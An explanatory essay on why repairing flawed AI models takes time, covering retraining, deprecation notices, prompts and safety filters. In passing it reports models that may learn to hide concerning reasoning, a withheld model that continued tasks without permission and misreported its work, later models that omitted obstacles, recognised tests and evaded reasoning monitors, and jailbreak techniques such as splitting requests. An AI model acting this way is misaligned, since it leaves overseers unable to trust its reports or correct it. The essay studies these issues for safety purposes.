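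A simple audit might have caught the large error. Redwood Research suggests reading exactly what the grader received in 100 random samples. If 8% of samples have the fault, the chance that none of the 100 has it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same audit would have only a 1% chance of catching a fault that affects one sample in 10,000.

An automated check scales better. Engineers can take a finished trajectory, change only the reasoning, and score it again. If the score moves by more than its normal random variation, the grader must have had access to the reasoning. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and building a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks. These are outsiders' guesses made after the fact, but they amount to little work compared with retraining a model.

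#### Did it do any harm?

OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had little effect, for three reasons. Letting the graders see the reasoning did not measurably change the scores they gave. A measure of how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning, and the properties of the reasoning that it measured did not change. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to the graders than the mistake had in any released model.

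Redwood Research mostly agreed. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models, and it thought these models' reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. Its main doubt was about rare thoughts. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the score only in those, the model could learn to leave out such remarks without noticeably changing the average scores or the general measure.

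For GPT-5.4 Thinking, 0.1% of 1.5% is 15 trajectories in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Redwood Research guesses that the whole run may have involved ten trillion tokens, so even this small share could mean that about 150 million tokens reinforced the unwanted behavior. It is unclear whether that is enough to change the model's habits. OpenAI's experiments are reassuring about the properties they tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but other properties may change faster. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the models learned to suppress concerning thoughts.

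The answer also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood Research found OpenAI's case reasonable if the unpublished details are favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes it chose its evidence to reassure people. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

The most direct evidence would be a second copy of each model, trained without the mistake. OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in the general measure. It did not do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company's reason may have been cost, but in any case the choice illustrates a difficulty with flaws that come from training. To find out whether a suspect stage did harm, engineers may have to repeat it correctly, which takes as long as building the repair. In the invented schedule, a team that suspected its reinforcement learning would spend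 15 days on retraining and evaluation just to complete the diagnosis. (If the result was good, it would at least have a corrected model at the end.)

#### What the next model inherits

OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on text from older ones, and the goblin case confirmed this. If an older model has learned to keep certain thoughts out of its reasoning, a new model can learn to do the same from that text, even if no grader ever saw the new model's reasoning. Redwood Research is "moderately concerned" that this will make flaws hard to fix in future models.

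This would be much harder to clean up than goblins, because a filter can find an unwanted word but not a thought that the older model never wrote down. A developer could avoid reusing text from any model with a known training error, but only if it had recorded which model wrote each example, and it would lose that model's useful examples too.

There is no direct evidence that this has happened. Redwood Research also suspects that other pressures matter more than the accidental grading. Training on final answers can change how a model reasons even when the grader sees only those answers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind the post about Anthropic, guesses that Claude writes down less of its reasoning than OpenAI's models, mostly because Claude sometimes reasons in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to see. If so, correcting the technical error would not fix the larger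 cause, and a company could pay for a full retraining without getting more candid reasoning.

### The model that OpenAI held back

A developer can avoid an urgent repair if it finds the flaw before release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, and the model never came out. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release.

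Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse in two ways. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, compared the model to a faulty product rather than a rogue machine.

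The regression followed an improvement in the same area. In its September safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The company had made changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Later that month, it was holding back Astra's successor for overstepping its authority. A safety improvement in one version evidently does not carry over automatically to the next.

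Jain gave a likely explanation, a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy, meaning that it kept working when it ran into difficulties. If a reward depends on finishing the task, a model that gets around an obstacle scores higher than one that stops to ask, unless another signal penalises unauthorised steps heavily enough. This mechanism is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the rewards it used. If so, the obvious correction, a stronger penalty for overstepping, could bring some of the laziness back and require another round of testing for both problems.

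Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not address the underlying problem. He asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. Anthropic's experience with the blackmail tests supports his point. Preparing separate tests of honesty and permission would take OpenAI extra time.

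OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model in the line, on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Those 50 days are not a reliable measure of how long it takes to retrain a model with a safety flaw. GPT-6.2 Astra may have come from a training run that was already under way, as GPT-5.5's was when OpenAI found the source of the goblins, or it may have been the cancelled model with some further training. Beaumont reported that OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before the cancellation, until it had "additional safeguards". The pause followed incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and it may account for part of the 50 days.

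On 26 October OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a third model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes tests of whether it heeds warnings and avoids deceiving users. Terra shares a version number with the cancelled Astra, but that doesn't establish that they came from the same training, so Terra's date can't be used to measure how long the repair took either.

OpenAI describes GPT-6.2's results in more detail than how it obtained them. According to its summary of the safety findings, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception". GPT-6.1 Astra had also given users inaccurate reports of its actions, so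 at least a related weakness survived into the model that OpenAI did release. The summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra rather than the cancelled model, so it does not show how much of the September regression OpenAI had removed.

The summary does describe one specific correction. OpenAI found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier ones, and adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz notes that this only partly mitigated the problem.

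Two other findings make any repair of these models harder to validate. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. That may be too pessimistic, since a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way. But a team that has just tried to train away a flaw needs to know whether the flaw is gone or the model has only learned to hide it during tests, and a five-day evaluation that the model can recognise may not show which.

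## How do the people and products that rely on a model delay its repair?

A corrected model that passes every test still has to replace the old one wherever people use it. OpenAI could do this within about a day in April 2025 because it ran ChatGPT itself. Replacement is slower when other companies have built products on a model, since a safer version can break their software and they may have good reasons to keep the old one.

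### Which of them can the developer see?

A company that sells access to a model through an API can usually see which accounts call the model and which version they ask for, but it can see much less of what happens to the replies.

| Who depends on the model | What they rely on | What its developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who tuned their prompts to the model's quirks | Behaviour that no document promises | The account and perhaps the prompt, but not the reason for its wording |
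| Businesses that fix a snapshot | One version staying the same | The account and the snapshot |
| Cloud resellers | Time to move their own customers | The reseller, but often not its customers |
| Owners of fine-tuned derivatives | The base model's weights | Derivatives it hosts itself, but not those that others train from published weights |
| Automated systems that parse replies | An exact output format | The requests, but not the software that reads the replies |
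| Individual users | A familiar tone and way of working | Its own users, but not people who use the model inside another company's product |

Before retiring a model, Anthropic emails customers who are actively using it through Anthropic's API. Customers on cloud platforms have to look up retirement dates themselves, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and Amazon Bedrock sets its own schedule. A model retired from Anthropic's API may therefore still be available on Bedrock.

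An emailed retirement notice can also go to the wrong person. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved projects off retired models. Notices didn't reach the right person when the account belonged to a contractor, and several developers learned of a retirement only when their requests began to fail.

Undeclared consumers are even further removed from the model's developer. If a clinic uses a booking tool whose supplier accesses the model through a reseller, the developer may know only the reseller. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists mapping the AI supply chain and correcting models after deployment as unsolved problems.

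### A safer refusal that breaks a parser

Suppose a firm sells pharmacies a tool that drafts answers to customers' messages. For each message, the tool asks a model for a reply in JSON, a structured text format, with one field for the answer and another for its urgency. A parser, which is software that pulls particular pieces of information out of a text, then extracts the two fields. The model's developer discovers that the model sometimes explains how much of a drug would be lethal. The corrected version refuses in an ordinary sentence that includes a helpline number. A person would understand this reply, but the parser can't find either field and stops with an error.

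A small share of refusals can cause a large outage. Suppose the firm handles 200,000 messages a day, the new model refuses 0.5% of them, and the software processes messages in batches of 50. If one refusal stops a whole batch, 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%, of batches fail. The model's 1,000 refusals a day then hold up about 44,000 messages.

The firm's engineers see a working system fail on the day the model changed. Their dashboard had shown no errors under the old version, because even a reply describing a lethal dose had both fields in the right places. They ask the developer to restore the old version. The developer now has an important customer reporting an outage and can't tell how many other parsers will break. People who no longer receive a dangerous answer have no reason to write in, so a manager who hears only complaints about the new version could easily decide to pause the rollout.

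The firm could change its parser to recognise refusals, perhaps in an afternoon. But if its pharmacies accept software updates only every two weeks, leaving the firm on the old version of the model until then means answering about 14,000 messages that the corrected model would have refused. The developer could instead train the model to refuse in the format the customer asked for, but this would take another round of building and validation.

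A parser that hides errors may be worse than one that stops at them. If it marks any reply it can't read as "not urgent", the safety fix makes someone in crisis wait longer. Kim found hidden failures in about 8% of genuine migrations. In one, a program for identifying dog breeds had lost its model and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Some evidence suggests that newer models change formats in this way. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. On one task with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the requested JSON, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. Chishti and colleagues ran the tests by hand through Claude's website, so the results show that such changes happen but give little idea of how often.

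Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) provided early evidence of changes between model versions. GPT-4's accuracy on one fixed task fell from 84% in its March 2023 version to 51% in the June version, as Dingler (2026) recounts in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*. The model also began formatting its code in ways that stopped it from running without edits.

### What do studies of prompt debt measure?

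Software without a parser can also depend on one version of a model through its prompts. Dingler uses the term "prompt debt" for prompts that nobody has tested or documented, phrases whose purpose nobody remembers, and hidden ties to particular models. Two research groups have counted the debt that programmers admit to in code comments, such as a note to refine a prompt later.

In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) examined 93,142 Python files, collected in January 2024 from projects that use language models, and found 6,042 comments admitting to a shortcut or unfinished work. They classified 998 of these by hand. Prompts were the largest category specific to language models, with 66 comments (6.6%). Together with settings, supporting frameworks, costs and fine-tuning, they made up 18%, so most of the classified comments described problems that were not specific to language models.

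In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) compared 159 language-model projects with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 other programs. Comments admitting technical debt made up 3.95%, 4.10% and 3.23% of all comments, respectively. The debt stayed for a median of 553 days in the language-model projects and 401 days in the machine-learning ones. The true percentages are probably lower, because 44% of the 377 comments they checked by hand were not debt. Their category "Model Dependency Debt" covers code waiting for new releases of software libraries, not model updates.

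Both studies measure maintenance burden, not repair delay, and one may not predict the other. A project with no problems noted in its comments might still fail as soon as its model changes. Dingler argues that most prompt debt is silent, because developers can't admit to a dependency that they have no test to reveal. Tests also cost money every time they run. With 1,000 examples, five attempts at each and three model calls per attempt, checking one new version takes 15,000 calls. Dingler's paper is an argument rather than a field study, and its trial used only eight support tickets. But the explanation is plausible, and it would mean that many customers discover their dependencies only when an urgent fix arrives.

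### Fixed versions keep known flaws in service

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends that customers use a snapshot, a fixed version of the model, so that they control when updates happen. Researchers need fixed versions too, because they can't repeat an experiment on a model that has changed or is no longer available. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models interrupts continuing and comparative studies.

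The stability of a snapshot also keeps its flaws in service. A developer can add a filter around a snapshot, but retraining its weights would make it a different model. The flawed version therefore stays in use until customers move to the corrected one or the developer retires the old one. If a company takes 20 days to correct a flaw and then gives six months' notice, customers who wait until the last day use the flawed version for about 200 days. Halving the correction time would shorten that by only 10 days.

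#### How much notice do companies promise?

OpenAI allows itself to retire a model faster when safety requires it. Google sells Gemini through two services with different retirement rules. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes one set, and the Gemini API's release notes, which Google updates as it retires models, describe the other.

| Service | Notice before retirement | Stated exception for safety | Requests after retirement |
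|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised and image models, and sometimes about two weeks for previews | Yes, for "safety or compliance concerns" | Fail, though some customers may be able to buy continued access |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | None | Fail |
| Google Cloud | A date announced once the next stable version is out, with new access blocked a month before | None | Typically fail |
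| Gemini API, from Google | From 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 103 for Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | Fail or go to a newer model |

Even without a stated exception, Anthropic and Google may be able to suspend a dangerous model under their general contracts, but customers have less warning that this could happen. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in urgent cases. By November, OpenAI had removed that sentence but kept the exception. Resellers can have their own exceptions. Microsoft's *Model retirements* reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency, with shortened notice, for compliance or security problems.

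Actual notice can be shorter than promised even without an emergency. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half the six months it promises for generally available models. OpenAI's list of retirements gives no reason.

Google has a faster method. On 8 October 2026, it began automatically redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, only 56 days after releasing the older model. Google did not describe this as a safety measure, but the same method could deliver a safety fix to every API customer at once, including those who don't read their email. But customers who request one model get another, and its format may differ. A researcher who misses the announcement could unknowingly compare results from two different models.

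#### What do customers do with the notice?

Many customers switch models only after the old one has shut down. Kim analysed 3,933 code changes linked to models that had already shut down, and corrected for false matches by having two people check a sample of 300. He estimated that 82% of genuine migrations came after the shutdown date. Only 40% of the late changes were repairs to a live product, and 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure, so not all of these projects were broken in the meantime.

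Longer notice seems to reduce late migrations. Of the migrations from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, 13% were late, compared with 89% of those from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days. Kim estimates that cutting notice from 180 days to 60 would multiply the odds of a late migration by about 4.5. However, the Assistants API required customers to rewrite code, which may have encouraged them to plan, and 97% of migrations from one OpenAI preview model were late despite 183 days' notice. Kim's data also include only projects that mentioned the retired model when they changed their code, so abandoned projects and private companies are largely missing.

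Users remain exposed to the old model's safety flaw during the notice period before its shutdown. After that, requests to the model fail, so a customer who takes months to migrate doesn't prolong the exposure. A company that shortens the notice period protects users sooner but breaks more products, some of which people may depend on for medical or other urgent help.

Fear of losing customers may be a weaker reason for delay than it seems. Only 8% of the migrations that named a new model went to a different company, and customers whose products had broken were no more likely than others to switch. These migrations followed ordinary model retirements, though, and a company's largest customers may have more bargaining power than open-source projects do.

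### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Individual users can also delay a model's withdrawal. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no overlap period. Many users protested. Some had lost a tool that suited their work, and others described losing a companion. Within days OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and it did so that month.

The warmth that many people missed was hard to separate from GPT-4o's known sycophancy. OpenAI's reversal of the model's removal suggests that a company withdrawing a flattering model should expect resistance from the people most attached to it, who may include some of those it harms. The reversal doesn't prove that protests would stop an urgent safety fix, because OpenAI had not presented the removal as one.

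GPT-4o left ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, six months after the first attempt. Four days later OpenAI removed the API name that pointed to ChatGPT's version of the model. Developers had been given about three months to move, and many teams were already testing GPT-5.1 as a replacement, as reported in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. The last dated snapshots are due to end in January 2027, more than 17 months after GPT-4o first disappeared from ChatGPT. (Those snapshots date from 2024, so they are not the version that flattered users in April 2025.)

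User attachment explains only part of this history, since businesses using the API had their own reasons to want time. Removing a model overnight also carries a safety risk, because someone who relies on a chatbot for emotional support could be badly affected by a sudden change. Notice gives them time to find other help. OpenAI now gives notice in ChatGPT as well. In May 2026 it announced 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5, according to its *Model release notes*. Even 30 days would be hard to defend for a model that is encouraging people to harm themselves.

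### Why can't a developer recall published weights?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer has no server to switch off and no reliable list of who has a copy. It can delete the files from its own page, and a licence might require people to stop using the old version, but enforcing that requirement would mean finding every copy.

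People also fine-tune, compress and combine published weights. Correcting the original does not change these derivatives, and their owners may have to repeat their training on the corrected version. Retraining takes a lot of work even when the developer hosts the model. In Kim's sample, migrating a fine-tuned application added a median of 693 lines of code, compared with six for an application that used only prompts, although just 62 of the migrations involved fine-tuning.

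A corrected release can still remove a flaw from most of a model's use. New users will usually download the latest version, and companies that host the model can switch all their customers at once. Suppose these companies handle 70% of the model's use and all adopt the fix within a week, while half of the remaining use eventually moves over. The release then removes the flaw from 85% of use. Repair time ends only when the flaw is gone for everyone, so the repair is never complete. How much the last 15% matters depends on the flaw. If the model gives bad medical advice, the release prevents most of the harm. The remaining use matters more if the model helps people make weapons, because those with the worst intentions are the least likely to update.

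Defenders of open weights see an advantage in this loss of control, because outsiders can diagnose and repair a model without waiting for its developer. A hospital could correct its own copy, test the fix with its software and install it on its own schedule, even if the developer had lost interest or gone out of business. In February 2025, for example, the search company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered politically sensitive questions the original had avoided.

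Research on entanglement gives this argument some support. Several studies of emergent misalignment used open models, which the researchers could retrain without a developer's permission. Outside researchers can rarely examine a closed model's weights.

However, outsiders who can retrain a model to remove a flaw can also retrain it to remove a safeguard or, as Łucki, Wei and colleagues showed, to restore abilities that unlearning had apparently removed. Each outside repair also fixes only the copies whose owners adopt it, so one organisation may be safe within a day while thousands of others never hear of the problem. To find out whether open weights speed up repairs, researchers would have to follow the same flaw in open and closed models and count the copies that nobody updated.

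## How much can prompts and filters fix without retraining?

A developer that hosts its own model can respond to a flaw by editing the system prompt or changing a filter, without moving anyone to new weights. Either change can reach users within hours and give some protection even to customers who have pinned a specific model snapshot, but the flaw stays in the weights.

### Three places to stop a bad answer

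Suppose a chatbot sometimes explains how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products. When someone asks about this, the developer has three chances to prevent a dangerous answer.

The first is the system prompt, which is part of the model's input. Adding a line there about cleaning products makes a refusal more likely, but the model may not follow it in a long or unusual conversation.

An input filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that scores the user's message. If the score passes a threshold, the user gets a refusal instead of the main model's answer. But the score is based only on the message, and a worried parent might ask a question in the same words as a poisoner.

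An output filter scores the reply as the model writes it and can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. But chat products display text as it arrives, so the user may have read the first few steps of a dangerous answer before the filter cuts off the rest.

Prompts and filters are quick to change because neither involves changing the main model's weights. The system prompt is a short text sent with every request, so an edit takes effect on the next one. A filter runs separately, so engineers can replace it without reloading the main model's hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Making a filter stricter may only require changing a single number, its threshold. Testing still takes time, and the prompt line that lowered Claude Code's scores had passed several weeks of testing.

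### Rapid response to a new attack

People keep inventing new jailbreaks, and a filter trained on earlier ones may miss them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rapid Response* that developers should plan for this, pointing to a leading defence that outsiders had publicly broken within hours of its release. They proposed watching for new attacks and blocking each kind after seeing a few examples.

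They tested the idea on six known kinds of attack against three models. For each kind, they gave a language model a successful example and had it write 1,000 attempts in the same style with other harmful aims. They then used these attempts, together with harmless questions, to update five defences.

Fine-tuning an input filter worked best. With one observed example of each kind of attack, it reduced the success rate of further attacks by 99.6% on average, and that of modified versions it had not seen by 93.6%. A list of suspicious text patterns is simpler to build and also did well against the original attacks, but it did much worse against the modified ones. Generating more attack attempts from each example helped a lot, while using a more capable model to generate them usually helped only a little.

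Even after a 93.6% cut in the attack success rate, a persistent attacker can still succeed. If an attack used to work half the time, it now works 3.2% of the time, and someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 48% chance of at least one success. Peng's team also chose the modified attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the new filter and design attacks to evade it.

The method mainly reduces the time needed to build a fix. It assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack by reviewing conversations afterwards, so it does not address jailbreaks that nobody notices.

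### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a description of what to block instead of examples of attacks. The description is called a constitution, but it is a list of permitted and forbidden content and has nothing to do with the document about Claude's character. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe four steps:

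1. Write the rules. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is allowed and helping someone buy restricted chemicals is not.
2. Have a model without safety training write requests and replies that fit each rule.
3. Vary them by translating and rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and have a model invent further attacks.
4. Fine-tune one model to score requests and another to score replies, using these examples and a pool of harmless ones.

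If a new danger appears, engineers can add a rule and run the steps again.

In a test of an early version of the filter, 405 people could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But that version refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts it hadn't been trained on, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

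The testing also exposed an error in the software surrounding the classifiers, which retraining the output filter would not have fixed. Users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply.

#### A cheaper successor

Further testing revealed two general weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a filter that reads the request and reply together, and then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed.

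| System | Added computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design with separate filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading request and reply together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and filter combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

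Most of the saving in the last row comes from the probe. The probe calculates a weighted sum of internal activity that the main model already produces as it writes. In an example from the paper, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate model. The probe passes roughly 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter.

Scoring every token makes it more likely that a harmless reply will be stopped, because a single false alarm ends the reply. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, about 0.1% of 1,000-token replies would be stopped by mistake, which is twice the final system's total refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not block an answer.

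The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better protection. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older design's rate, they would have expected 3.7, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The paper also compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% in 2025, but its own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for only a small part of that drop.

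#### Repairing a filter in public

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, research biology and attempts to copy the model by training on its replies, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that two days later the company was changing course on one safeguard, which had quietly downgraded certain requests.

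On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic had seen the technique uncover some software vulnerabilities, but considered them minor and already known.

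Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic also had to wait for the government to lift its order, so the 19 days without access don't show how long the filter took to build. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

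The biology filter had the opposite fault: it blocked too much legitimate work. To correct it, Anthropic rewrote the rules with detailed exceptions, consulted experts, made new training data, retrained the filter and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* on 7 August, 59 days after the model's release, that blocks had fallen by about 85%. An engineer can tighten a threshold in minutes, but a filter that has to separate similar requests needs its own small training pipeline and validation.

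### How Grok's instructions caused harm overnight

Engineers can change the instructions given to a model within hours, but they can also introduce a fault that quickly. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated software that ran before the model and accidentally restored the obsolete instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts that month. According to xAI, the instructions made Grok draw on existing posts by X users, including extremist ones, and the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

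xAI stopped Grok's X account from replying 16 hours later. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that people could still use the chatbot privately, which fits xAI's explanation that the fault was in the software for the X account. The company removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

On 9 July, before xAI gave this account, Musk had blamed the bot for being "too compliant to user prompts", Engadget reported. Both explanations can be true. A model that follows instructions closely is easy to fix with a new instruction, but a bad instruction can also do more damage for the same reason.

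xAI had already had similar trouble twice that year. In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said that an employee had added it and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025). They could do so because xAI let users read the prompt. In May, Grok began making false claims about attacks on white South Africans in unrelated conversations. xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review to modify the chatbot, which seemed normal again the next day.

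Nobody could have made such a change to the weights overnight, because training and evaluation would have taken days at least. Several people would have had the chance to see the result before users did. If a company lets engineers skip those checks in an emergency, it also makes it easier for mistakes to reach users at other times.

### When patches pile up

Developers usually add a prompt line or filter as a stopgap. It may stay for years because removing it takes work and brings no visible benefit, and each later patch then has to work alongside it.

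Sculley and colleagues described a similar pattern in prediction models and called it a correction cascade. A team that needs a slightly different result from an existing model trains a second model to adjust the first one's output. This is quick, but the second model depends on the first one's particular errors. After several corrections, improving one part can make the whole system worse.

Suppose a chat model flatters people, so its developer adds an instruction to challenge users' claims, and the replies become more balanced. Six months later a retrained model no longer flatters anyone, but it still receives the instruction and starts arguing with people who are right. If engineers test the new weights only with the old prompt, they may conclude that the retraining failed.

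The number of combinations of rules to test grows quickly. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and a twenty-first adds 20 more. A company that serves five models has five times as many to test, because a rule that works on one model may not work on another. False alarms also add up. Ten independent filters that each block 0.05% of harmless requests would together block about 0.5%.

A separate filter reads only text, so engineers can move it to a new model fairly easily. A probe is harder to move because it reads one model's internal activity. Cunningham's team, for example, used Claude Sonnet 4.5's own activity in the system that guards it. A new model needs a new probe, and even a round of corrective training might shift the activity enough to require retesting. This dependence is close to a correction cascade, and Anthropic accepted it in exchange for much lower running costs.

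Fable 5's filters create another dependency, because the software sends the requests they block to an older model, Opus 4.8. Replacing Opus 4.8 would therefore change the answers Fable 5 users get to those requests, even if nobody changed Fable 5 or its filters.

#### Patches can hide the flaw

Rerouting also made Fable 5 hard for outsiders to test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate it because the filters blocked some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Such tests show how the whole product behaves, which is what matters to most users, but very little about the underlying model.

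Engineers inside a company can switch the filters off for a test, so if they overlook a flaw, it is probably because the complaints have stopped. A filter that catches 99% of bad replies removes most of the evidence that the model needs retraining, and the flaw returns in full if the filter breaks. OpenAI's instruction telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins likewise left the habit in the model's weights. A developer can avoid overlooking such flaws by regularly testing the model without its patches, though this requires still more validation.

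### When the filters delay the model

In November 2026, inadequate filters held up the release of finished models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause delayed some launches.

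Amodei disclosed the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. The pretraining delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The six weeks therefore don't indicate how long the filters need.

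A filter that was good enough for one model may be too weak for the next because each attempt it misses can do more harm. If a new model makes each successful misuse ten times as harmful, a filter that missed 5% of attempts must now miss only 0.5% to keep the expected harm the same. Engineers could reach that rate by lowering the threshold for blocking, but this also blocks more legitimate work, as Fable 5's users found. Improving the filter without blocking more legitimate work takes new data, training and testing.

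The pause is direct evidence that the supposedly fast layer can be the slowest part of a release, though Anthropic has not published the test results behind it. The pause concerned models that had not yet reached the public, so it was not a repair. A repair could be delayed in the same way if a developer withdrew a dangerous model and could not restore access until it had a better filter.

### Which flaws suit this remedy?

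Filters work best when the harm is visible in the text. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a filter can recognise them without knowing anything about the user. Prompt edits suit flaws with a narrow trigger, such as using the wrong tone in one feature or citing bad sources on one topic.

Cybersecurity is harder, because a defender looking for a weakness in a program asks for much the same help as an attacker. In *AI #173*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued during Fable 5's suspension that no filter could separate the two finely enough, so Anthropic would have to either allow requests similar to the forbidden ones or remove much of the model's ability to code. The new filter's success against the reported jailbreak suggests that he was too pessimistic about blocking any single technique. But the filter also raises more false alarms on ordinary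 coding, as one would expect from his argument.

A filter usually can't detect dishonesty from the text alone. If a programming assistant reports that all the tests passed, the sentence looks the same whether or not it is true. A checker would have to run the tests again, and to check a claim about a week of research, it might have to repeat much of the work. A prompt that tells the model to report failures honestly may help, but a model that misreports its work may not follow that instruction either.

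Poor judgement over a long task is hard to filter for a similar reason, since each step can look reasonable by itself. Deleting a folder is fine if the user wanted it gone but disastrous if it held the only backup, and the evidence of which is true may be 100 steps earlier. False alarms also add up when a filter checks every step. A filter that wrongly stops 0.05% of steps would interrupt about 9.5% of 200-step tasks.

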